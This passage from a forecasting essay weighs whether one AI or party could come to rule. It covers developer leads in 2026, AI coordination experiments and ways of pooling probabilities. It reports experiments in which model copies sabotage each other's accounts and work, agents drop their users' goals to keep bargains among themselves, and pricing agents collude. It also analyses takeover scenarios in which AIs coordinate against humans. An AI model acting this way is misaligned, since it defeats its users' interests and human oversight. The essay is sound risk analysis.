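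Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not change anyone's estimate of their frequency much, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero could do only one thing. How much a single case should change an opinion depends on how surprising it was. Suppose a leap this large has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period if AI progress is unusually lumpy, and a 10 percent chance if it is ordinary. Someone who gave the lumpy view a 1 percent chance should raise it to about 5 percent after one leap and about 20 percent after two. This calculation treats the case as a random draw, but Yudkowsky picked the most striking result he knew of.

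DeepMind published the method behind its Go program, and in May 2018 Facebook released a program of the same kind that beat top professionals. DeepMind's leap had looked enormous, but its lead lasted about seven months. The lead would probably have lasted longer if DeepMind had kept the method secret.

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in about forty measures of technological progress. They found ten events that each advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the atomic bomb, which greatly increased the energy released by a given weight of explosive. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 far larger than any before it. The researchers looked where they expected to find large jumps, so the count overstates how common they are. Most of the jumps also gave their owners little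 power over anyone, and the *Great Eastern* even lost money as a passenger ship.

### AI developers in late 2026

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* Hanson observed that machine learning systems at the time were relatively close in ability. That is still true of the leading companies' models. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, and Google's best model 50. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. On 18 November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third with 61, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release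 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

So first place passed from one company to another and back within about three weeks. But Google had at first opened Carbon only to selected users, so someone who counts only models available to everyone might say that Anthropic led throughout. Epoch AI, using a different index, also found a close race. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 23 October, and Fable 5.2 set a new record less than three weeks later (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

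The size of a gap depends heavily on the test. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model had scored 55 on the older version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, the gap with Opus was 12 points on the new version, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests, and 60 percent of the index now came from tests with private questions or answers.

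Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones shows how long an ability stays exclusive to closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Time behind the best closed models |
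|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, best American model, same date (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, average in early 2026 (Epoch AI) | Several | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The average for early 2026 comes from Epoch AI. The two cybersecurity estimates come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, which matters because skill at breaking into computers is especially relevant to a takeover.

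Under the formula, Kimi's 93 days would be a factor of 1.2 if capacity doubled every year and about 100 if it doubled every two weeks. Test scores cannot show which factor is closer, because a point on an index does not stand for a fixed increase in power. A model that answers 5 percent more questions correctly may be only slightly more useful, or it may be the first that can finish some valuable kind of task.

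A rival with an equally good model can still be much weaker if it has fewer chips to run it on. According to Bogaart and colleagues' newsletter, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. If a Chinese project matched the best American model tomorrow, China could run only about a seventh as many copies as the United States. But a system that is months behind the best AI can still be well ahead of the world's defences. In a controlled test described in the same newsletter, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that had not yet reached users and working out which flaws they fixed.

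### Discoveries made twice

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from the entries of a square matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix with n rows in a number of steps polynomial in n. Anthropic proved that the number of steps grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI proved the same with the smaller exponent 5/4. The difference suggests that neither company simply copied the other.

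A second case became public in early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that by 3 December American security agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were urging a rapid change to newer encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a further joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first and withheld their methods.

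Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus and natural selection. The usual explanation is that people who know the same things and work on the same problems tend to find the same answers. AI companies share research, staff and designs, so we should expect them to often make the same discoveries at about the same time. This makes it less likely that a large advance will be one that only a single team can find.

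Two companies announcing the same result on the same day is weaker evidence that they are close than it seems. First, people don't see the results that one company has and keeps to itself. Second, the two may have finished at quite different times. A company that already has a proof has every reason to release it within hours of a rival's announcement, so same-day publication is compatible with either company having been weeks or months ahead.

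Inventors who make a discovery at nearly the same time can also end up with very unequal power. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, and his company had a legal monopoly on telephones in the United States until the 1890s. A lead of a few hours was enough because the law gave exclusive rights to only one of them. A short lead might matter as much for the AI that Yudkowsky imagined seizing the internet's poorly defended computers.

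The two companies instead warned others about their cryptographic discovery. Once everyone has changed to newer encryption, knowing the weaknesses will give little advantage. But Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered beforehand, and that some could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A project that alone discovered such an ability and kept it secret would have an advantage that no index measured.

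### Unreleased models and AI-run research

All the comparisons of 2026 models use release dates, which can hide a company's lead. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and tests it until June, while another finishes an equal model in May and also releases it in June. The public sees a tie, but the first company was four months ahead. Raschka says of his own figures that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

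On 27 November, before any of these announcements, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information about a major advance in code-breaking that the laboratories had not yet released. He had no firm information about more dangerous advances, but he took rumours of them seriously because earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs had often been correct. So the companies did have important results that outsiders could not see, although at least two companies had the code-breaking advance.

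Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and keep their discoveries to themselves. So far they have kept many of their methods secret but have continued to release products. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. Each release brings in money and lets competitors learn something from the model's answers. But a company could sell one model while using a better one for its own research, in which case frequent releases would be a poor sign of openness.

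AI-run research could widen a lead that looks small today. Suppose that a system twice as capable improves twice as fast in percentage terms, because it does the research that produces the next system. Its ability is then inversely proportional to the time left before a date at which the formula gives infinity, much as in Roodman's model of world output. Suppose also that a follower is on the same curve, three months behind. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower a year before the leader's date, twice as capable three months before, four times as capable one month before, and 14 times as capable one week before. Something would stop the growth before it became infinite, but by then the follower might be far less capable than the leader, even though it was still only three months behind.

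We should therefore expect close scores in 2026 whether or not a large lead is coming. A better sign is whether the time gap shrinks as progress gets faster, as Kokotajlo's corrected argument predicts for developers who rely on shared research. The figures are mixed. Raschka found gaps at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 175 for Amazon Ergo. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed, but Barry's later estimate is near the top of AISI's newer range. If the gap stays at three months while the doubling time falls, followers will drop further behind in ability.

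The supply of chips may limit this. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and an extra million of them would achieve little if each had to wait its turn. Suppose the speed of progress were proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. A project with 90 times as many AI researchers as its rival and the same number of chips would then move about nine and a half times as fast, which is still a great advantage. To move 90 times as fast, the leader would also need to buy more chips, take them from others or design systems that can learn from fewer experiments.

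## When many AIs count as one

A project with a million AI researchers gains little from their number unless they work towards the same goal. Whether they do also determines which past cases apply to them. Suppose four companies run 40, 30, 20 and 10 million copies of their models. If we count each copy separately, each holds a hundred-millionth of the total. If we count models, the largest holds 40 percent. If all four models side with each other against humans, they count as one holder with 100 percent.

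| How the copies behave | What they resemble | Past cases that apply |
|---|---|---|
| All follow one plan, and none would desert it | One ruler | Empires and coups, but without disloyal generals or disputed successions |
| They divide the work under a manager, and each has its own task | A firm | Large companies and monopolies |
| They have the same abilities and spread at others' expense, but nobody decides for all of them | A species | Modern humans and Neanderthals |
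| They react to the same news in the same way, without a plan | A crowd | Bank runs and traffic jams |

Even a crowd can do great damage. For example, depositors who all withdraw their money on the same morning can destroy a bank, although they could not run one.

### Copies of one model

The simplest reason to treat many AIs as one is that copies of a model are identical, so they may all want the same things. Barnett doubts this because competing projects train their models separately, and companies then adjust even a single model in different ways for different uses. He also knows of no strong argument that copies would unite automatically. They may have indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. For example, two copies that each want "my task" to succeed want different things. The case for unity is much stronger if training produces impersonal goals, such as a world with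 as many paperclips as possible, because copies would then want the same thing, whichever of them makes the paperclips.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of the same model had conflicting tasks. Researchers told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. They ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the more recent Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

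The fighting supports Barnett, since identical models had different goals once people gave them conflicting orders. The truces are more ambiguous. In many of them the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs they held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for in order to keep the bargain. An ability to make peace among themselves could help AIs avoid harmful conflict, but also help them form a coalition.

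### Agreements and merged goals

AIs with different goals could act as one if they were better than people at making binding agreements. They might even merge by building a successor that pursues both goals and giving it their resources. In Fearon's model, if the stronger of two AIs had a 60 percent chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, war would be worth 50 to the stronger AI and 30 to the weaker. A successor that spends 60 percent of the resources on the stronger AI's goal and 40 percent on the weaker's would leave both better off than war would. The difficulty is checking that the successor will honour these terms and that neither AI has kept a copy of itself in reserve.

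Barnett points out that present AIs cannot merge, and his argument depends on AI coordination improving gradually enough for people to notice and pull back. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people, and he would leave the problem of perfectly coordinated AIs to our smarter descendants.

This reply depends on people wanting to pull back, but better coordination also makes AI more useful, so companies that profit from each improvement have a reason to keep going. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that systems of many agents will be nearly everywhere and will no longer depend mainly on elaborate prompts.

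Binding agreements already change how AI agents behave. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Recent models consistently defected when they played only once. The researchers then tried to encourage cooperation through repeated play, reputations, mediators who choose on the players' behalf, and contracts that attach payments to actions. Mediators and contracts worked best.

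For example, suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. In the experiment, the rules of the game guaranteed payment. AIs planning to overthrow a government could not enforce their deals in court, so they would need another way to enforce them.

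### Reasoning alike without talking

Some theorists think copies may not need a contract to cooperate. If two copies reason in exactly the same way, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so both have a reason to cooperate. Barnett answers that decision theory is a smaller difficulty than communicating and combining efforts without waste, which large organisations find hard even when their members want to cooperate.

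Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the theorists' idea by telling models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose that when a model cooperates, its partner does the same with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b on average, and mutual defection is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half. Six of nine models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always did at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at 100. With more than two players, cooperation became much harder.

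In the prisoner's dilemma, both players only need to do the same thing. Many joint tasks require them to do different things, and identical reasoning can then get in the way. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games with copies of themselves. The models were told they were playing with copies but could not communicate. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the standard prediction for uncoordinated players in nearly all the two-player games. Several small models did almost as badly as possible when the players had to choose different actions. In games with four to six players, the small models mostly did worse than the standard prediction once each player had three possible actions. The researchers did not test the two leading models in these larger games because of the cost.

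Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a similar problem with simulated servers. In one test, nine agents each had one job to finish. One server could complete six jobs and the other could complete two, so the group could have finished eight. When all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the larger server was working again, they all chose it, finishing six jobs and leaving the smaller server idle. Every agent knew the right facts, but none had any signal to use the smaller server.

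Giving each agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, led two other models to spread their requests across the servers. Any company can number its copies, so this obstacle to acting as one may be easy to remove.

Without such differences, copies act alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning pushed agents towards the same road even though they never communicated. In one mixed group, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

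### Rivals who conquer the same people

AIs with different designs and goals might still share a grievance against humans, who own them and can shut them down. Barnett considers this a significant problem but thinks people can solve it, for instance by giving AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. Rights to own property and make contracts would also give AIs more means to revolt, so the effect depends on whether their motive or their means changes more.

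The colonial precedent suggests that AIs could take control from humans without sharing a grievance or even being at peace with each other. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European powers that had often fought one another agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, and no African ruler took part. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. Rivalry sped up the conquest, because governments seized land partly to keep it from each other. When British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, France withdrew, and Britain went on to rule the Sudanese.

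One forecaster drew this comparison in an online exchange. He thought it plausible, though at most 80 percent likely, that several AI groups would compete. Even if they did, he thought they would very likely coordinate to disempower humans. They would look like a single ruler to humans, but the AIs themselves would see a conflict among many parties that eventually ended in a settlement.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) expects rivalry between AIs to help humans. One AI might stop another from exterminating people if it thought its rival would gain more from their extinction, and people could recover some strength while the AIs fought. Two historical cases give this some support. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies, partly because both empires found a buffer useful, although it had to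 give up land to each. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europeans and defeated an Italian army in 1896.

How much humans gain from AI rivalry depends on whether any AI needs their help. Suppose a coalition needs more than half of all power to get its way. If two AIs hold 48 and 47 percent and humans hold 5, humans can decide which AI wins. If five AIs hold 19 percent each and humans still hold 5, any three AIs can win without humans, and two cannot win even with their help. Humans then have no influence, even though power is more evenly divided among the AIs.

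Being needed during a conflict also doesn't protect an ally once it ends, as Spain's allies in Mexico discovered. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, points out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, but it also warns that a long war among AIs could kill humans who were not its targets. Rivalry among AIs therefore protects humans only if some of the AIs care about them or continue to need them.

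### How teams of agents perform

Recent experiments have measured how far AI agents act as a unit when people want them to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, with one copy as a manager who assigned parts of a job to the other eight, the programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

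Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, and the agents had to choose between them.

The share of cases Claude Mythos Preview caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make a team behave more like one agent.

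Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part, and often none of them tested or repaired the whole program. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting repairs accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The nine copies did not automatically behave like one agent even though they had the same goal, but a small change in how people organised them closed much of the gap.

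*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator that acted for all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could communicate.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
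| Queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, which involved group meals and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The researchers then reran episodes in which teams had failed. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 percent of reruns when software stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages, compared with 46 percent without that restriction.

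These are the kind of losses from communication that Barnett describes, and they grew with team size. In the computing task, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents in teams of four did anything at all, compared with only 10 percent in teams of sixteen. A leader told to rank jobs by value more than made up for the losses in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of sixteen.

Agents coordinated much more easily when they only had to match each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents set prices for competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Customers faced something close to a monopoly even though the sellers remained separate.

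A joint refusal to work might be equally simple, since every agent would only have to stop. Even agents that can't share a clinic's calendar well could do that. But seizing and running a country would require dividing up work, which teams in these experiments often did badly.

The experiments show that, at least for present models, agents need organisation to act as one. But none of the experiments gave agents lasting goals of their own or a chance to gain by joining together against humans, so they don't show how AIs would behave if they had strong reasons of their own to unite. The teams also had at most a few dozen members, so the results provide little evidence about a million copies working together for months.

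### One survivor or lasting competition

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether competition among AIs tends to leave one survivor. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to finish its defences first. Let A be the time an attack takes to prepare, D the time a defence takes, and L the second AI's lag behind the first. The leader strikes at time A, and the follower is safe from time L + D. Only one AI survives if

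A < L + D.

The time each AI takes to become powerful doesn't affect whether the leader wins, because it delays both equally. If the follower is three weeks behind and needs one week to prepare, the leader wins if it can strike within four weeks. So even a short lag doesn't protect the follower if the leader can attack quickly.

The draft tentatively argues that attacks will be quicker than defences. Suppose a computer system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender will have repaired the flaw the attacker found only one time in ten. If the defender finds and repairs nine, that chance rises to 90 percent, so heavy spending can shift the advantage to defence.

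More rivals also make a single survivor less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each of four rivals, it would defeat all four only 41 percent of the time. AIs unsure whether they are ahead would have more reason to defend than to attack, since a rival might strike first.

Wu argues that competition could last for a long time, though not forever. The leader's progress may slow as improvements become harder, and it needs time to turn a breakthrough into power. Secret projects may survive because the leader doesn't know about them. Wu also thinks that building a counterforce usually takes less time than achieving domination, which in the model means that D is smaller than A. But the follower also has to make up its lag, L, so D plus L must be less than A. Wu's argument is therefore stronger for close competitors than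 for those far behind.

Wu also assumes that the parts of a single AI system would never betray it, because their interests would be identical. The fights between copies in Anthropic's experiment make that doubtful when the parts have separate tasks. A divided AI might be slower to attack, which would help its rivals.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, partly for Fearon's reasons, that AIs will not avoid conflict by bargaining. They accept that dropping this assumption could favour a multipolar outcome. Moderately good agreements would preserve many AIs, but if agreements were nearly perfect, AIs might merge their goals completely and become one.

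The length of the period also matters, because competition can end in any year, while a singleton might never lose power. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that one AI defeated or absorbed the rest, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. If that yearly chance halved every year as defences improved, the total chance would stay below 2 percent however long the competition lasted.

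## Combining the classes into a probability

A forecaster who thinks several reference classes are relevant to AI has to combine their base rates into one probability. The result depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each class and which kind of average they use.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose three reference classes give a 1, 17 and 83 percent chance that one party will rule. The 1 percent could come from taw's class of failed prophecies of a new world. Freitas-Groff's variant of Laplace's rule gave 17 percent for farming and industry, and 83 percent for life and human intelligence. The ordinary average of the three is about 34 percent.

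A second method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three odds are 1/99, 17/83 and 83/17, and their geometric mean is the cube root of their product. The last two multiply to 1, so the mean is the cube root of 1/99, or about 0.216, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 percent.

| Weights | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
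|---|---|---|
| Equal | 34% | 18% |
| Half on the 1% class, a quarter on each of the others | 26% | 9% |
| Half on the 17% class | 30% | 18% |
| Half on the 83% class | 46% | 32% |
| 1% class left out | 50% | 50% |
| 17% class left out | 42% | 18% |
| 83% class left out | 9% | 4% |

The ordinary average depends mostly on the 83 percent class and falls from 34 to 9 percent without it. The geometric mean also depends heavily on the 1 percent class, rising from 18 to 50 percent when that class is left out. If the failed prophecies implied 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 4 percent. No historical record is long enough to distinguish 0.01 percent from 1 percent.

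The ordinary average suits someone who thinks exactly one of the classes is the right guide but doesn't know which. The geometric mean is more natural for someone who treats the three figures as separate judgements of the same question, each partly right.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff made the fullest attempt to combine reference classes for AI. He looked for sets of events that could plausibly have seemed, in advance, to include the arrival of superhuman AI. He used them to estimate the chance of human extinction and the extent of "takeover", which he defined as the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that superhuman AI would control. Four classes gave estimates of takeover within fifty years.

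| Class | What he measured | Range | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of land, biomass or wildlife taken | Nearly 0 to 50% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Governments and companies | Share of spending, assets, workers or citizens | 5 to 50% | 20% | 29% |
| Major inventions | Chance that an invention transforms the world | 1 to 18% | 14% | 9% |
| Current AI | Share of the economy if automation trends continue | 34 to 69% | 31% | 56% |

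Each row summarises several measurements. For new species, one starting point is that humans use about half of the world's land. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knew the other seven had taken no sizeable share of resources from anyone. The human share averages about 6 percent across the eight great apes and about 0.1 percent across some 450 species of primate. The same fact about land gives three estimates, and the choice between them depends on whether AI resembles humans in particular or clever animals in general.

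Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. If it needed as much time as a new species does, it would control almost nothing after fifty years. If its speed depended on the number of computations it performed, fifty years would be enough to repeat all of human history. He gave the two assumptions equal weight, so the fifty-year figures for species are half of the eventual ones. He did the same for governments and companies.

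When averaging, he began with equal weights and reduced them for estimates that largely repeated each other. He sometimes departed from this rule when he found the case for a class especially strong. He gave new species the most weight overall. His overall range of 5 to 60 percent for AI's share of humanity's current resources has a mean of about 16 to 26 percent.

The 16 percent is the ordinary average of the four classes and matches the table. The 26 percent, his geometric mean after fifty years, looks like a mistake. His geometric means are 0.8 percent after ten years and 3.3 percent eventually, so the fifty-year figure should fall between them. Pooling the odds in the table's last column with equal weights gives about 5 percent, and extra weight on species would lower that further. The ordinary average for current AI can't be right either, because it is below the lowest estimate in its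 range.

He called the work rough and invited others to change the weights, so these errors matter less than they would in a finished study. The choice of average matters more. For extinction within fifty years, the same evidence gives an ordinary average of 3.75 percent and a geometric mean of 0.03 percent, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### What the total leaves out

Freitas-Groff's takeover figures apply to AIs as a group, not to one system ruling alone. For example, he counts the fact that about 99.9 percent of people are citizens of some state as evidence that organisations come to control nearly everything. But those people belong to almost 200 states, and the most populous, India, has only about 18 percent of them.

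The figures are also shares, but a forecast about who will rule needs a probability. An expected share of 16 percent could mean that AIs have a 16 percent chance of taking everything, or that they are certain to hold 16 percent, in which case nobody has taken over. The average is harder to interpret because he combines shares of land and spending with the row for inventions, which gives the chance of a transformation. He told a reader that AI control need not leave people powerless, because people might still decide what the AIs did with the resources.

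To get from his figures to a forecast of a single ruler, one needs at least three more estimates: the chance that AIs end up in control at all, the chance that they would then act as one, and the chance that a single human group would rule the world if humans kept control. The calculation is

P(one ruler) = P(AIs in control) × P(one AI or united group, if AIs are in control) + P(humans in control) × P(one human group rules, if humans are in control).

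Suppose that AIs have a 16 percent chance of ruling, and that if they don't, a single human group has a 5 percent chance. If AIs in control had an even chance of being united, the total chance of a single ruler, AI or human, would be about 12 percent. It would be 6 percent if their chance of being united were 10 percent, and 19 percent if it were 90 percent. None of the four classes gives much help in estimating whether AIs would be united. Humans took half of the world's land without ever acting as one, and inventions and automation trends have no will that could be united or divided.

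### Adjusting a base rate

A forecaster can start from one base rate and adjust it, instead of averaging many classes. In a footnote, Freitas-Groff recommends doing this with odds. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were coming, divided by how likely it would be otherwise. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

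The pooled estimate is 18 percent, or odds of 0.216. Suppose the leading companies' models would have a 60 percent chance of staying as close as they are now if one party were going to rule, and an 80 percent chance if power were going to stay divided. Their closeness then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers the odds to 0.162 and the probability to 14 percent. Suppose the forecaster next meets a good argument that copies of one AI would stay united, and judges that an argument this good would be three times as likely to exist if one AI were going to rule. The odds rise to 0.486 and the probability to 33 percent.

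People who start with very different probabilities will still disagree widely after seeing moderate evidence of this kind. The same two adjustments would move one person from 1 percent to 2 percent and another from 83 percent to 92 percent. To go from 1 percent to 50 percent, the first person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99.

It is also easy to count the same consideration twice. Someone who chose the rise of humans as the reference class because AI will be more intelligent than people shouldn't multiply the odds again for the same reason. The arguments that AI can copy itself and that it can do without human soldiers partly overlap, since both are reasons to think that it wouldn't need allies. Multiplying their full ratios would exaggerate their combined force.

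A large adjustment can also be a sign of a poor base rate. A comment on *Multitudinous outside views* describes a disagreement on a forecasting site about whether a 58-year-old woman in an American jail would survive the rest of the year. One forecaster started from ordinary death rates for women of that age, which gave a 0.3 percent chance of death, and thought 10 percent was far too high because it would require very strong evidence. The commenter thought those rates were the wrong place to start because natural death was not the main risk. The base rate for conquest among states has the same weakness if AI would gain power in ways that no state could.

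### Letting causes set the weights

The weights can also come from a judgement about causes. Suppose farming is the right guide if rivals can copy the leading AI quickly, and the rise of humans is the right guide if they can't. With the earlier figures, the chance of one ruler is 17 percent in the first case and 83 percent in the second. If there is a 90 percent chance that rivals can copy quickly, the overall chance of one ruler is 24 percent. It rises to 37 percent if the chance of quick copying is 70 percent, and to 50 percent if that chance is 50 percent.

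This is more practical than choosing weights by feel, because people who disagree can investigate how quickly companies reproduce each other's results, while they may have no way to investigate whether AI is "like farming." The 17 and 83 percent are still based on two cases each, so a good estimate of copying speed would fix only part of the forecast.

Understanding the causes of a trend has sometimes helped people foresee its end. For decades, computer processors ran at ever higher speeds. Chip makers knew that electric current would leak as transistors shrank, and in 2001 the industry warned in its roadmap of obstacles within a few years. Speeds stopped rising at the old rate around 2004. Yet despite its warning, the industry kept publishing speed targets that were far too high until the 2007 edition of the roadmap.

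*Multitudinous outside views* confidently predicts that, on difficult questions, combining causal understanding with reference classes will work better than only choosing the classes more carefully. But it also warns that extra detail often makes forecasts worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some forecasters replaced a simple trend with a model of how the disease spread, ran it a hundred times, and got a narrow range of outcomes. Then schools reopened or people changed their behaviour, and the true figure fell outside the range. A detailed model of an AI takeover could produce the same false confidence, and forecasters would have no weekly figures to correct it with.

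A commenter on the essay pointed out that, whatever weights forecasters use, they weigh only the classes that come to mind, and nobody has a list of all the possible ones. The commenter recommended being less certain of the result for this reason. Another reader offered 100 dollars to anyone who solved the problem of choosing between classes by the end of the following year.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argue that a single probability may be the wrong way to express such ignorance. They describe a die with one side known to have a star and three more that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1/6, which they call its belief, and at most 4/6, which they call its plausibility. Similarly, a forecaster might think that 10 percent of the evidence clearly favours a single ruler, 30 percent clearly favours divided power, and the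 rest fits either. The belief in a single ruler would then be 10 percent and its plausibility 70 percent. A range this wide reflects how little the evidence settles, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover would still have to choose a point within it.

### Why forecasters disagree

People who try to combine all the evidence still end up far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a spring 2023 project with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

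The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said the reason was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk, not anything they heard in the project. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

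The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, after which many large mammals died out. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12 to 20 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. For a sceptic who starts at 1 percent, one comparatively informative question has a 20 percent chance of an unfavourable answer, which would raise the estimate to 3.4 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

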